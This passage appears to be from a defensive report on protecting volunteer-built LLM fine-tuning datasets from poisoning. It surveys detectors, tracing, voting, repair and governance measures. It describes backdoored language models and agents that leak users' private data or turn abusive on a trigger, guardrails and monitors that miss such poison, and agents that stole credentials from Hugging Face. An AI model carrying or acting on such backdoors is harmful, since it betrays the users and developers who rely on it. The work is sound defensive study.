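Bouaziz and colleagues don't report how much legitimate text the filters would have discarded. On a multilingual project, a perplexity cutoff might remove good Slovak text because the scoring model was trained on little Slovak. Fluent poisoned examples would probably pass both filters.

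### Answers that surprise a half-trained model

Wan, Wallace and colleagues tried a filter that looks for surprising answers instead of bad writing in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), an early study of poisoned instruction data. They fine-tuned models on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets, plus 100 poisoned examples that wrongly labelled negative texts mentioning James Bond as positive. A model with 3 billion weights then made the same mistake on 93 percent of new negative texts that mentioned him.

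The researchers looked for the poison by training a model for two passes through the data and measuring its loss on every example. Loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded answer. It is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. An example with a wrong label should have a high loss, because the model learns to predict the right label from most of the other examples.

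Dropping the 6.3 percent of examples with the highest loss removed half the poison, which was about 50 examples, along with about 265 good ones. Deleting the same number at random would have removed only about six poisoned examples. After it was retrained on the remaining data, the model mislabelled 35 percent of the James Bond texts, and its accuracy on ordinary examples was 3 percent lower.

The result depended heavily on when the researchers measured the loss:

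| Passes through the data before measuring loss | Share of the dataset to drop to remove half the poison |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4 percent |
| Two | 6.3 percent |
| Six | 53.2 percent |

After six passes, the filter was no better than deleting examples at random, because the model had learned the poisoned examples along with the rest. Wan and colleagues could identify the best time to filter because they knew which examples were poisoned, but a dataset project would have to guess.

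They also found that training less could weaken the attack without filtering. Stopping after two passes instead of ten cut mislabelling from 93 to 21 percent but lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 percent. Training for ten passes at a tenth of the learning rate cut mislabelling to 30 percent and lowered ordinary accuracy by 8 percent.

The filtering test covered only wrong labels. The researchers also poisoned models with correctly labelled examples, 100 of which caused 56 percent of the test texts to be mislabelled, but they don't report how well the filter would have found these. In a dataset of conversations, many questions have no single right answer, so a filter that flags examples with high loss early in training might catch an honest volunteer's joke as well as a poisoned limerick.

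### Outliers inside the model

A model turns each example into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and similar examples tend to get similar numbers. Poisoned examples may have something in common there even when their text looks ordinary. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) lists several methods that search for such patterns. One of them, called spectral signatures, works like this:

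1. Record the representation, r, of every example and subtract the average, r̄.
2. Find the direction, v, in which the examples vary most.
3. Give each example the score ((r − r̄) · v)², which is high if it lies far from the average in that direction.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores.

This method only works if the poison causes much of the variation in the data. A group that makes up a share ε of the data, at a distance D from the rest, adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between them. For 100 limericks among OpenAssistant's 69,614 assistant messages, this is about 0.0014 × D², so the limericks would have to be about 26 units away to add a variance of 1. If the honest messages vary more than this between languages, the method may pick out a language instead of the poison.

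Sorting messages by subject first would make the limericks easier to separate. Among 107 marmalade answers, 100 of them limericks, a distance of about 4 between the two groups would add the same variance. But the average would lie close to the limericks, so the seven legitimate answers would get the highest scores and the project would delete them. Someone has to look at the groups before deciding which one to remove.

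A similar problem affects a striking recent failure of spectral signatures. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned datasets to make models favour a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They filtered the data with spectral signatures, then trained GPT-4.1 Mini on the remaining examples. When asked for its favourites, the model named the chosen subject 36 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the subject. Deleting a random tenth of the data worked at least as well as filtering.

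But every example in these datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The test doesn't show how well the method would work with 100 poisoned examples among tens of thousands. This attack also seems harder to carry out on a large community dataset. Its success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number, so a group would have to supply a large share of the data.

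Outlier filters could also do the most damage where a multilingual project has the least data. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) finds that training methods designed to help under-represented groups can mistake poison for legitimate examples. An outlier filter could do the reverse and treat a small group's legitimate examples as poison. OpenAssistant's handful of Slovak messages, for example, would look unusual in almost any comparison with the rest of the dataset.

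### Four detectors and 100 poisoned examples

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested detectors under conditions closer to those of a community project. They simulated a company that collects questions and answers from the public, and mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones from an existing mathematics dataset. The poison made the trained model more likely to reveal questions that other people had contributed. This attack matters less for an open dataset, where anyone can read the questions, but the poison is a useful test of detectors because it looks like normal material.

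Three of the detectors measured how unusual a text was. The researchers ran each on the instructions, the responses and the two together, and flagged the most unusual 2 percent. The fourth was a language model that classified each instruction-response pair as suitable or unsuitable for training.

The best result came from Context Vector Data Description (CVDD), which learns what normal text looks like and measures how far each text departs from it. When it examined only the responses, its precision was 36.9 percent and its recall 38.8 percent. Its F-measure, or F1 score, was 0.378 out of a possible 1. For every 100 poisoned examples, these are the approximate results of four of the ten tests:

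| Detector and what it examined | Poison caught | Poison left in | Good examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD, responses | 39 | 61 | 66 |
| CVDD, instructions and responses | 14 | 86 | 91 |
| Simplified Isolation Kernel, responses | 2 | 98 | 98 |
| Language-model judge, instructions and responses | 4 | 96 | 240 |

The actual counts for the first three rows would differ slightly because the researchers removed duplicate texts before running those detectors. Five of the other six tests caught no poisoned examples.

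The sixth, a detector called DATE applied to the instructions, has a recall of 40 percent, but this figure is misleading. Its precision was only 2 percent, so about two of the roughly one hundred instructions it flagged were poisoned. If those two were 40 percent of the total, only about five different poisoned instructions remained after the researchers removed duplicates. Counting repeated instructions might have exposed this poison better than any of the four detectors, although Furukawa and Oprea don't report trying it.

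CVDD's best result is far better than chance, since flagging 2 percent of the examples at random would catch about two of the 100 poisoned ones, but it would still leave 61 in the data. In a separate experiment with only 50 poisoned examples, one model reproduced 8.8 percent of other people's questions almost word for word, up from 2.4 percent without poison. The 2 percent cutoff was also set to match the true share of poison, which a real project wouldn't know.

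### Language-model judges

A language model used as a judge can assess an example's meaning as well as its style. It can detect poison very well when the poison is visible and it knows what to look for. Draganov and colleagues gave a judge a detailed description of two disguised attacks from earlier research, reconstructed with harmless questions. For each attack, it removed all 1,035 poisoned examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. Another judge, given no such description, caught every example of a standard backdoor triggered by an odd made-up word.

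The same approach failed against the researchers' own attack. Even when they told the judge how the attack worked and which subject it promoted, it caught between 1.4 and 5.8 percent of the poisoned examples. Having another model reword every answer usually weakened the attack but didn't reliably stop it.

The less informed judge first read 1,000 examples to identify suspicious themes, then searched the whole dataset for them. A dataset project could do the same, but a random sample would probably contain too few limericks for a judge to notice a theme. The judge would be much more likely to notice one if it reviewed the messages one subject at a time.

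In *Malice in Agentland* (2025, revised 2026), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues tested judges on data for AI agents, which carry out tasks on websites or with software tools. They poisoned traces, the step-by-step records agents learn from. Agents trained on these traces sent users' private information to an attacker when they encountered a trigger. The researchers screened the traces with four guardrail models, which companies use to recognise harmful content.

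When the poison went directly into the training data, no guardrail caught more than 8 percent of it. The one that caught the most, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged 9 percent of clean website traces and 52 percent of clean customer service traces. Customer service agents routinely handle addresses and credit card numbers, which triggered the guardrail even in clean traces.

In another experiment, poison entered the data through websites that a data-collecting agent visited, and the guardrail AprielGuard caught 69 percent of the poisoned traces with no false alarms. That would still have left more than 370 of the 1,242, and 225 had been enough for the backdoor to start working in the earlier test on website data. In the customer service test, the most sensitive guardrail would have left 158 of 200 poisoned traces, and 100 had been enough for a 97 percent success rate.

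Boisvert and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to context. Sending data to another computer, for example, may be what one user asked for but theft from another. They also used GPT-5 mini to monitor the trained agents. It caught every malicious action on websites with no false alarms, but in customer service it caught none and flagged 89 percent of the harmless actions. A project therefore shouldn't assume that a judge that works on one kind of data will work on another.

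### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Suppose a user reports that a model answered in verse when asked about marmalade. The project can then look for the training examples that most made that answer more likely, rather than searching the data for anything unusual.

One way is to compare gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights. If a training example and the bad answer have gradients that point the same way, learning from the example makes the bad answer more likely. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, describe a method called TracInCP, which adds up this similarity over several saved stages of training:

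influence = sum over stages of (weight of the stage × gradient of the example · gradient of the bad answer)

UTrace builds on this idea to score contributors instead of single examples. It counts only each person's most relevant examples, because an average over all their work would hide a small amount of poison. If someone contributed 495 ordinary messages that each scored 0 and five limericks that each scored 0.9, their overall average would be only 0.009, while the average of their top five would be 0.9.

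Rose and colleagues tested UTrace against ten attacks on image, text and malware data, and report that it worked even when several contributors split the poisoned data between them. But their models were classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels, so the results don't show how well UTrace would work on a chatbot fine-tuned on thousands of volunteers' conversations.

Tracing also has to start from a bad answer, and a backdoor may never produce one that anyone notices. Rose and colleagues assume that people report problems honestly, but acknowledge that someone could submit false reports to incriminate an innocent contributor.

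### Leaving out one contributor at a time

A more direct test is to retrain the model without one contributor's data. If the bad behaviour disappears, that contributor was probably responsible. Testing every OpenAssistant contributor this way would take about 13,500 training runs. Some methods use a shortcut called unlearning, which adjusts the finished model to approximate one trained without that data.

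Even an exact version of this test fails against coordinated accounts. If 20 accounts contributed five limericks each, removing one account would leave 95 limericks and the backdoor would probably survive, so the test would clear all 20 accounts in turn. In a simplified setting, Rose and colleagues showed that exact unlearning fails completely if just two contributors hold copies of the same poison.

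The project could avoid this problem by leaving out groups of accounts, if it had some idea which accounts belonged together. It could leave out everyone who joined in a particular week, or a set of accounts that sockpuppet detection had linked. The backdoor should disappear if the group included most of the 20 accounts, but the project would still need to know which behaviour to test for.

### Looking for accounts that teach the same thing

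FoolsGold, a defense designed for federated learning, compares contributors with each other. In federated learning, participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the changes to a central server. False accounts that serve one attacker should send unusually similar changes, so FoolsGold gives those accounts less weight. In principle, it could catch a hundred friends working together as well as one person's sockpuppets, because it looks at the changes the accounts send rather than who runs them.

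Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of comparison on language-model fine-tuning in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, with poor results. In their attack, malicious participants trained on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, which lowered the share of safe responses by as much as 70 percentage points. None of the six existing defences they tried, including FoolsGold, recovered more than 4 points.

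They explain that honest participants were training the model to answer ordinary questions fully while attackers were training it to answer harmful ones fully, and that both changed the model in such similar ways that the defences couldn't distinguish them. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) likewise reports that defences of this general type are often unstable on large language models and miss subtle malicious behaviour.

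A dataset project has each account's examples, so it could calculate how they would change a model. But an account that contributed only five limericks gives it little to measure. Honest volunteers may also write similar examples, for instance if an Aya ambassador asked everyone at a session to write about local food. FoolsGold would give their work less weight because of that similarity.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

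Deep Partition Aggregation doesn't try to recognise poison at all. The developer divides the dataset into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote on every answer. Each poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its part. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, then p poisoned examples can't change the result as long as:

2p < n₁ − n₂

The 2 is there because a model that changes its vote takes one vote from the leader and may give one to the runner-up. With 1,000 models voting 700 to 200, the result is safe from up to 249 poisoned examples, no matter how clever they are, which none of the filters can guarantee.

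To withstand 100 poisoned examples, a developer would need at least 201 models, even if all of them gave the same answer before the poisoning. Splitting Aya's 204,114 pairs among them would give each model only about 1,015, or an average of 16 per language. The developer would also have to run all 201 models for every question.

Assigning all of an account's examples to the same model would reduce the number of models needed. If 20 accounts had written the 100 limericks, they could affect at most 20 models, and 41 models would be enough. Three would be enough against a single account, while a hundred accounts with one limerick each would bring the number back to 201. The guarantee would then depend on how many accounts the attacker had, so measures that make accounts harder to obtain would strengthen it.

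Deep Partition Aggregation's guarantee is for classifiers, whose votes are easy to count. Two hundred chatbots given the same question could write 200 different acceptable answers. They could vote on each token instead, but unpoisoned models often word the same answer differently, which would shrink the majority and weaken the guarantee. A brief search found no test of the method on a chatbot fine-tuned on community data.

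### Repairing a trained model

Developers can also accept that some poisoned examples will get through and try to remove their effects after training. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), such methods typically need access to the model's internal workings and a small set of clean examples. A developer who fine-tunes an open model already has that access and can get clean examples by checking a few dozen by hand.

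Ordinary training on clean examples often doesn't remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues trained backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, and the attack success rate stayed above 90 percent.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, got better results with a more elaborate method. The developer plants a few harmless backdoors in the data before fine-tuning, then uses 128 clean examples to train the fine-tuned model to ignore their triggers. The method is meant to make the model treat all its backdoors alike, so that removing the known ones also removes the attacker's.

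In tests where a trigger made models abusive, the method reduced attack success rates from as high as 96 percent to under 1 percent. Ordinary training on the same 128 examples left them above 69 percent in five of eight cases. The method also made Qwen3-8B 1 to 6 percentage points worse at following normal instructions. The attackers had poisoned 20 percent of the data, a much larger share than a small group could easily supply to a big project.

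Repair is easier when the developer knows what kind of harm to expect. Ye and colleagues recovered up to 69 percentage points of safety by training the combined model on examples of safe and helpful behaviour. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) replaced replies that a program had flagged as toxic with polite ones, then trained the model to prefer the replacements. This reduced toxicity even when the program missed most examples of one kind of abuse. Neither method would likely help with limericks, because they are neither unsafe nor toxic.

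All these repairs protect one model and leave the poison in the dataset.

### Inspecting a trained model

Before a release, a dataset project could fine-tune a test model on the data and examine how it behaves, which would show the combined effect of all the examples. However, the project would need to know what to ask the model. Draganov and colleagues found that direct questions about a model's preferences raised suspicion in every test of their basic attack, but also in 30 percent of tests on a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

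Some inspection methods raise too many false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues tried Watch the Weights, which checks the changes fine-tuning made to a model for signs of a backdoor. It caught every malicious task but also flagged 97 percent of the harmless customer service tasks and all the harmless website tasks. The researchers blame the clean data they used as a baseline, which didn't resemble the tasks closely enough.

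*Localize-and-Detect* has a much lower false alarm rate. It looks for attacks in which a whole type of task, such as writing verse, acts as the trigger. It compares a model's predictions on 141 types of task before and after fine-tuning, and selects the three types where they changed most. It then searches for words or phrases that appear in at least 60 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task but never in the original model's.

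The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 where the attack succeeded at least 60 percent of the time. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. When the researchers replaced the other training data with ordinary chat examples, which are closer to a community dataset, the method identified the right task for eight of 12 models, including all seven with successful attacks.

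But the inspector has to put the right task on the list. When the researchers left it off, the method labelled 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It would miss the limericks unless the list included questions about marmalade. Even then, it could still miss them, because it searches for repeated wording and a hundred limericks might share only a rhyme scheme.

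## What rules and platform features would help?

No check catches every poisoned example, so a project's rules should also make poison easy to trace and remove after publication. OpenAssistant and Aya follow some of the rules below, and wikis or software projects use others. The table marks a measure "Tested elsewhere" if people use it outside dataset projects, whether or not anyone has tried it against a poisoning group.

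| Stage | Measure | Who acts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Keep the writer's account code with each example | Project, and anyone who merges its data | Existing practice at OpenAssistant and Aya |
| Before release | Record who reviewed each example | Project | Proposed |
| Before release | Close submissions early and review them | Project | Tested elsewhere, on wikis |
| Before release | Audit a sample | Project | Existing practice at Aya and Thiomi |
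| Before release | Require two people to approve each merge | Maintainers | Tested elsewhere, in software |
| At release | Sign a fixed, numbered version | Maintainers, with the hub's tools | Tested elsewhere, in software |
| At release | Publish a record of the checks | Project | Existing practice, in part, at OpenAssistant |
| After release | Accept private reports of problems | Project and hub | Tested elsewhere, in software |
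| After release | Withdraw one account's work | Project | Proposed |
| After release | Notify people who trained on the data | Hub | Proposed |

### Before the release

A project can withdraw someone's work only if it knows which examples they wrote. The account codes that OpenAssistant and Aya publish can disappear when somebody merges the data into a larger collection. Curators should copy these codes into the new collection, along with the source dataset's name and version and the example's original number. If a program made the example from a template, the record should also identify the template's author.

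Reviewers need codes too, so that developers can see which accounts keep approving each other's work. A vote contains no writing, so a reviewer's code reveals less about a person than a writer's code does. Some reviewers might still worry about complaints from people whose work they rejected. The project could give reviewers new random codes in each release and keep the list linking codes to accounts private.

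Closing submissions a few weeks early gives reviewers time, but it also gives a hostile group time to delete honest answers that nobody can then replace. During those weeks, a project should require two people to agree to each deletion.

Auditors would learn more from a few examples on every subject than from a random sample. Suppose a program sorted OpenAssistant's 69,614 assistant messages into 700 subjects, and volunteers read three from each. At a minute per message, the reading would take 35 hours. If 100 of the 107 marmalade answers were limericks, the volunteer who read that subject would have a 99 percent chance of seeing at least two. A random sample of the same size would include at least two about 81 percent of the time, but they might be hundreds of messages apart and go to different readers. Sorting by subject wouldn't help if the trigger were a phrase that could appear in questions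 on any subject.

Many software projects require a second person to approve a change before it enters the main copy. A dataset project could do the same for each batch of examples and each outside dataset it adds. This would stop a trusted maintainer from adding poisoned data alone, provided the second person had time to check the data. At XZ Utils, the second person would have been the exhausted maintainer who had given the attacker access because he needed help with the work.

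### Fixing and signing a version

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter in one example produces a different hash. A maintainer can sign the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that they have the file the maintainer signed. The signature doesn't show that the contents are sound, since it also covers any poisoned examples that reviewers approved before the release.

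Hugging Face keeps a history of changes to each dataset, lets owners sign their changes, and lets developers download a specific version. Developers who don't choose a version get the latest one, which may differ from the one they examined.

In November 2026, an account on the hub used this kind of switch to spread malware through model files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) describes two models that came with a harmless script for formatting prompts. Four days after creating the repositories, the account's owner replaced the scripts with ones designed to trick users into running a program hidden in the model file. People who kept the first version had the hidden program, but not the script designed to make them run it. A dataset's owner could similarly publish clean examples, wait for developers to approve them and then add poison.

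Thieves can steal signing keys, so a project is safer if it requires more than one signature. Suppose each of three maintainers has a 5 percent chance of losing a key to a thief in a given year. If any one key can sign a release, the chance that a thief could do so is about 14 percent. If a release needs two signatures, the chance is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

That is 0.7 percent. The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, so it doesn't apply if the maintainers keep all their keys in one place. The safeguard also doesn't protect against maintainers who work together.

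Each release should include a record of how many people read the audit sample, in which languages, and what they rejected. For Zulu, where one person wrote all of Aya's new pairs, the record could show that no other speaker had checked them. The project could still publish the Zulu data and let developers decide whether to use it.

### What Hugging Face's scanners look for

Hugging Face scans uploads for viruses, leaked passwords and dangerous code in pickle files, which store Python objects and can run commands when opened. It also shows results from other companies' scanners.

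The hub's scanners miss some malicious code. In February 2025, researchers found two models that had evaded its pickle scanner, according to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*. A fake language model found in March 2026 had been on the hub for three days, and every scanner had either returned "No issue" or not yet finished (Ali, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, 2026). Even when the hub flags a model as unsafe, it may not block access. Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026) describes another model that anyone could still reach after it had been flagged.

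Popularity doesn't show that a file is safe either. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a malicious copy of an OpenAI release. The copy had more than 200,000 downloads and was among the hub's top trending repositories before Hugging Face removed it. If OpenAI had signed its release, developers could have told the copy from the original by checking the signature.

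The security publisher malspark found the two models with replaced scripts when it scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners had raised no alert about the two that contained malware. The scan concentrated on prompt scripts and hidden programs, so it did not count everything malicious on the hub. In May, The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) had reported hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and ClawHub, a site for add-ons to AI agents.

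These scanners would pass the marmalade limericks even if they caught all malicious code, because they look for files that could harm a computer, and a limerick is ordinary text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) similarly distinguishes malicious code from behaviour that a model has learned.

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and saved models can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. A file scanner might find nothing wrong with such a dataset, because the harmful action happens only after someone trains an agent on it and deploys the agent.

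Hugging Face could make its labels clearer. A developer who sees "No issue" beside a dataset might think somebody has checked the examples. "No malware found" would be more accurate, and the hub could add a separate line showing whether the project has published an audit.

### Stolen accounts

A thief with a maintainer's login doesn't have to pass any of the checks on contributors. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) describes a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face by the company Truffle Security. It found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. They included 237 Hugging Face tokens that could change repositories and 70 with administrator rights over an organisation's account. (A token is a password that programs use.)

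Someone with a stolen write-access token could add a hundred poisoned examples to a finished dataset without joining the project or meeting a reviewer. There is no known case of this on a community dataset. Maintainers can reduce the risk by using tokens that work on only one repository and expire soon, and by storing their signing keys where someone with a stolen hub token can't get them. The hub could let owners require a second maintainer's approval for every change to a published dataset, including changes made with a token.

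The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 stole credentials. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it had verified its own software packages as clean, but for public datasets it gave the weaker assurance that it had found no evidence of tampering. An owner who had signed a dataset and kept a copy of its hash elsewhere could have checked independently whether the release had changed.

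According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face said that the only customer content the intruder accessed was challenge solutions in five datasets. This is reassuring about the break-in, but it doesn't show whether volunteers had submitted poisoned data to a dataset earlier.

### When the moderators are the problem

Most of these rules give maintainers and moderators more power. On Croatian Wikipedia, a small group of administrators used such power to promote disinformation from at least 2011 until 2020. They slanted articles towards the Croatian far right and blocked editors who objected. For several years, the article on Jasenovac, a Second World War concentration and extermination camp, called it a "collection and labor camp". The article also gave Holocaust deniers' estimates the same weight as historians' estimates.

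Serbian Wikipedia was about the same age as the Croatian edition and faced similar threats, but it avoided a takeover. To find out why, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill interviewed 15 people, including five from the Croatian edition and four from the Serbian one, for *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023). They concluded that both editions were attractive targets because they had large audiences and covered subjects that mattered to nationalists. The editions differed in how they shared and limited power.

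A founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled giving administrator rights to people who stayed and edited for a month. Those who stayed for two months could appoint administrators. On Croatian Wikipedia, one member of the group was for a time practically the only active editor who could appoint others. Another member appointed friends to posts, two of them as CheckUsers, whose job was to expose sockpuppets. The group agreed on its positions in private chats on Discord and Telegram before presenting them to everyone else.

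Serbian Wikipedia also had written rules for removing administrators. Only accounts at least three months old with enough recent edits could vote in administrator elections. On Croatian Wikipedia, the group used sockpuppets to rig these elections. Croatian Wikipedia's page about administrators still had no removal procedure in June 2021.

The study relies on a few people's memories, so it can't show how much each difference mattered. Serbian Wikipedia also had more people to resist a takeover. It has averaged 318 active editors a month since 2016, compared with 181 on the Croatian edition. But the takeover contributed to this gap, because some Croatian editors left when the site became hostile.

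Outside oversight eventually worked, but it took about a decade. Editors had complained since about 2007, and newspapers had covered the problem since 2010. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) reports that a discussion on Meta, the site where volunteers from all Wikimedia projects coordinate, got the group's leader banned from every project in November 2020. The Wikimedia Foundation then commissioned an outside expert to investigate. The expert's report, which the Foundation published in June 2021, recommended that the Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions choose their administrators jointly, and warned that the banned administrators might return under new names.

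The report called the failure to resolve earlier complaints a "significant weakness" in how Wikimedia governs its projects. The Wikimedia Foundation's head of trust and safety conceded that the Foundation hadn't adequately understood some of the risks. In the discussion below the article, Smallbones credits volunteers with the change and describes ten years of trying with little help from the Foundation.

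A dataset project could set fixed terms for moderators, write down the grounds for removing them and let only established accounts vote. It should also name somebody outside the project to hear appeals. In a multilingual project, moderators from other languages could hear appeals with a translator's help. The hub's staff could also hear them, but would often have to judge disputes in languages they don't read.

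Outsiders might find poison added by a dataset's moderators harder to spot than the changes to the Jasenovac article. The person hearing an appeal would therefore need access to deleted messages, reviewer codes and the record of who approved each merge.

Serbian Wikipedia's generosity with administrator rights would be risky on a dataset, because someone as patient as the XZ Utils attacker could easily stay for two months. But keeping power among a few old friends is also dangerous, as Croatian Wikipedia's editors discovered. A dataset project could appoint many moderators and require any two of them to agree before they add, delete or publish anything. Choosing the second moderator at random would be safest, so that friends couldn't always approve each other's decisions.

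### Reports, withdrawals and notices

Hugging Face users can report a dataset to the hub or start a public discussion on its page. Reporting a dangerous backdoor in a public discussion would tell everyone how to trigger it in models already in use. Software security researchers usually report a flaw privately, give the maintainers time to fix it and then publish the details. A dataset project could follow the same procedure. The person reporting the problem should also send the report to the hub, in case the maintainers planted the backdoor or don't answer.

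False reports can also get good work removed. When someone reports an account, the project could leave that account's examples out of the next release until a second person has examined them, instead of deleting them immediately.

If the accusation is correct, the maintainers should publish a new version without the account's work and mark the old version as withdrawn. In a dataset like OpenAssistant's, removing the account's messages would also remove other people's replies to them. The project could put those replies in a separate file so volunteers can write replacements for the missing messages.

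Researchers may still need the old version to repeat an experiment or study the attack. The Python Package Index, where programmers publish and download Python software, lets an owner "yank" a faulty release. Installation programs then skip it unless somebody asks for that exact version. A hub could treat withdrawn datasets the same way.

Withdrawing a poisoned dataset doesn't remove the copies people have already made. Ayrey describes a working Amazon cloud key that somebody pasted into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats, and about 18 copies of it spread from there. The key's owner could make every copy useless by cancelling the key. Poisoned examples can't be cancelled this way, so everyone who has a copy has to delete it and then decide what to do about any model trained on it.

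When a project withdraws examples from a dataset, the hub is in the best position to tell developers who trained on it. Developers on Hugging Face can list the datasets they used to train a model, and each dataset's page then links to that model. The hub could message the developers of every linked model, but developers don't have to say which datasets they used. Dataset owners can also require people to share a username and email address before downloading. This would give the project a mailing list, but it would put off some users and miss anyone who got the data from another site.

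A notice should include a machine-readable list with the number and hash of each withdrawn example. A curator who had merged the dataset into a larger one could use the hashes to find exact copies, even without the original numbers. The hashes wouldn't match edited or translated copies.

The notice should also tell developers, at least privately, what triggers the backdoor and what it does, so they can train against that behaviour, as Souly and colleagues did with their German backdoor. Otherwise, they would have to retrain the model without the withdrawn examples or guess what to test.

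### Official guidance and the law

Governments have published advice on protecting training data, but volunteer projects don't have to follow it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies poisoning attacks and describes defences against them. It advises dataset publishers to provide hashes and developers to check them.

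*AI Data Security*, which American, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies published in May 2025, is also advice, mainly for government bodies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends tracking where data came from, checking its integrity with hashes and using digital signatures to authenticate changes. Hashes and signatures would expose tampering with a finished dataset, but not poison that a volunteer submitted before the maintainers signed the dataset.

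Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 for the rest.

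These duties fall on the provider of the finished system. A volunteer group that only publishes a dataset isn't a provider, although it could become one if it also released a high-risk system. The Act also requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and help they will give its provider. It exempts most suppliers who release their work under a free and open-source licence, and this exemption would probably cover an open dataset.

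Article 15 could still affect volunteer projects indirectly. A company that has to explain how it guards against poisoning would have reason to prefer datasets with signed versions and audit records. It might also decide that paying for private data is simpler than defending its use of data from thousands of strangers.

### Who does the work, and who pays?

Kharazian and colleagues found that volunteers often prefer writing articles to policing other people's. One of the administrators who took over after the Croatian group's removal spent so much time dealing with vandalism that they had little left to write the rules the site needed. A dataset project that asked the same few people to audit every release could lose them.

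Auditors would be hardest to find for small languages, so requiring two independent auditors for every published language would probably exclude the languages that most need volunteer data. Aya's 65 languages would require 130 auditors, far more than its 84 Language Ambassadors, unless some could cover more than one language. Publishing unaudited languages with a clear label seems better.

Contributor records also pose a greater privacy risk in small languages. If a language has only five contributors, a neighbour could use demographic details like those Aya publishes to recognise one of them and find everything that person wrote. Projects could leave these details unpublished for small groups but let an auditor consult them in private.

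Signing, keeping records and requiring two approvals for a merge make more work for maintainers, but a new volunteer would hardly notice them. Account requirements and identity checks make joining harder, and on wikis even a simple account requirement prevented many good edits. A project should therefore start with the rules that affect maintainers.

*The Future of Open Human Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2025) suggests another way to keep volunteers. It proposes a shared, open pool of feedback from communities that use and improve their own specialised models. Speakers of a small language, for example, could correct a model's answers, add the corrections to the pool and get a better model in return. This would give people a reason to keep contributing after the excitement of a launch fades.

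This arrangement could also improve security, because the people who supplied the data would use the model every day. If it began answering questions about marmalade in verse, one of them might notice and know where to report it, though they would be less likely to find a rare trigger. However, constant feedback would also let attackers submit poisoned data at any time, and if the model learned from it immediately, the project would have no time to review it. New feedback should stay in a separate collection until the project has checked it and published the next fixed version.

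Volunteers shouldn't have to carry the whole burden of checking data that companies use to make money. Invest in Open Infrastructure's *Surfacing shared incentives* argues that AI companies have their own reasons to fund shared collections, since good documentation and quality control make training data more valuable. Reviewing strangers' answers takes judgement, and Brookings' *Three principles for growing an AI ecosystem that works for people* argues more broadly that people's contributions to AI, including their judgement, should be protected and fairly valued.

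Audits needn't cost much. Hiring two auditors per language for ten hours each, at $25 an hour, would have cost Aya $32,500. Any company that trained on the data would have benefited, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Hugging Face or a foundation could collect a small contribution from every large commercial user. Governments would be a better source of money for languages that companies have little interest in.

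Paying auditors can bias their work. An auditor who earns money for each approved example will be tempted to approve too many, so hourly pay is safer. A sponsor that chose the auditors could also discourage them from reporting problems that would delay its model. The project or an independent body should choose the auditors and publish their findings, even if those embarrass the sponsor.
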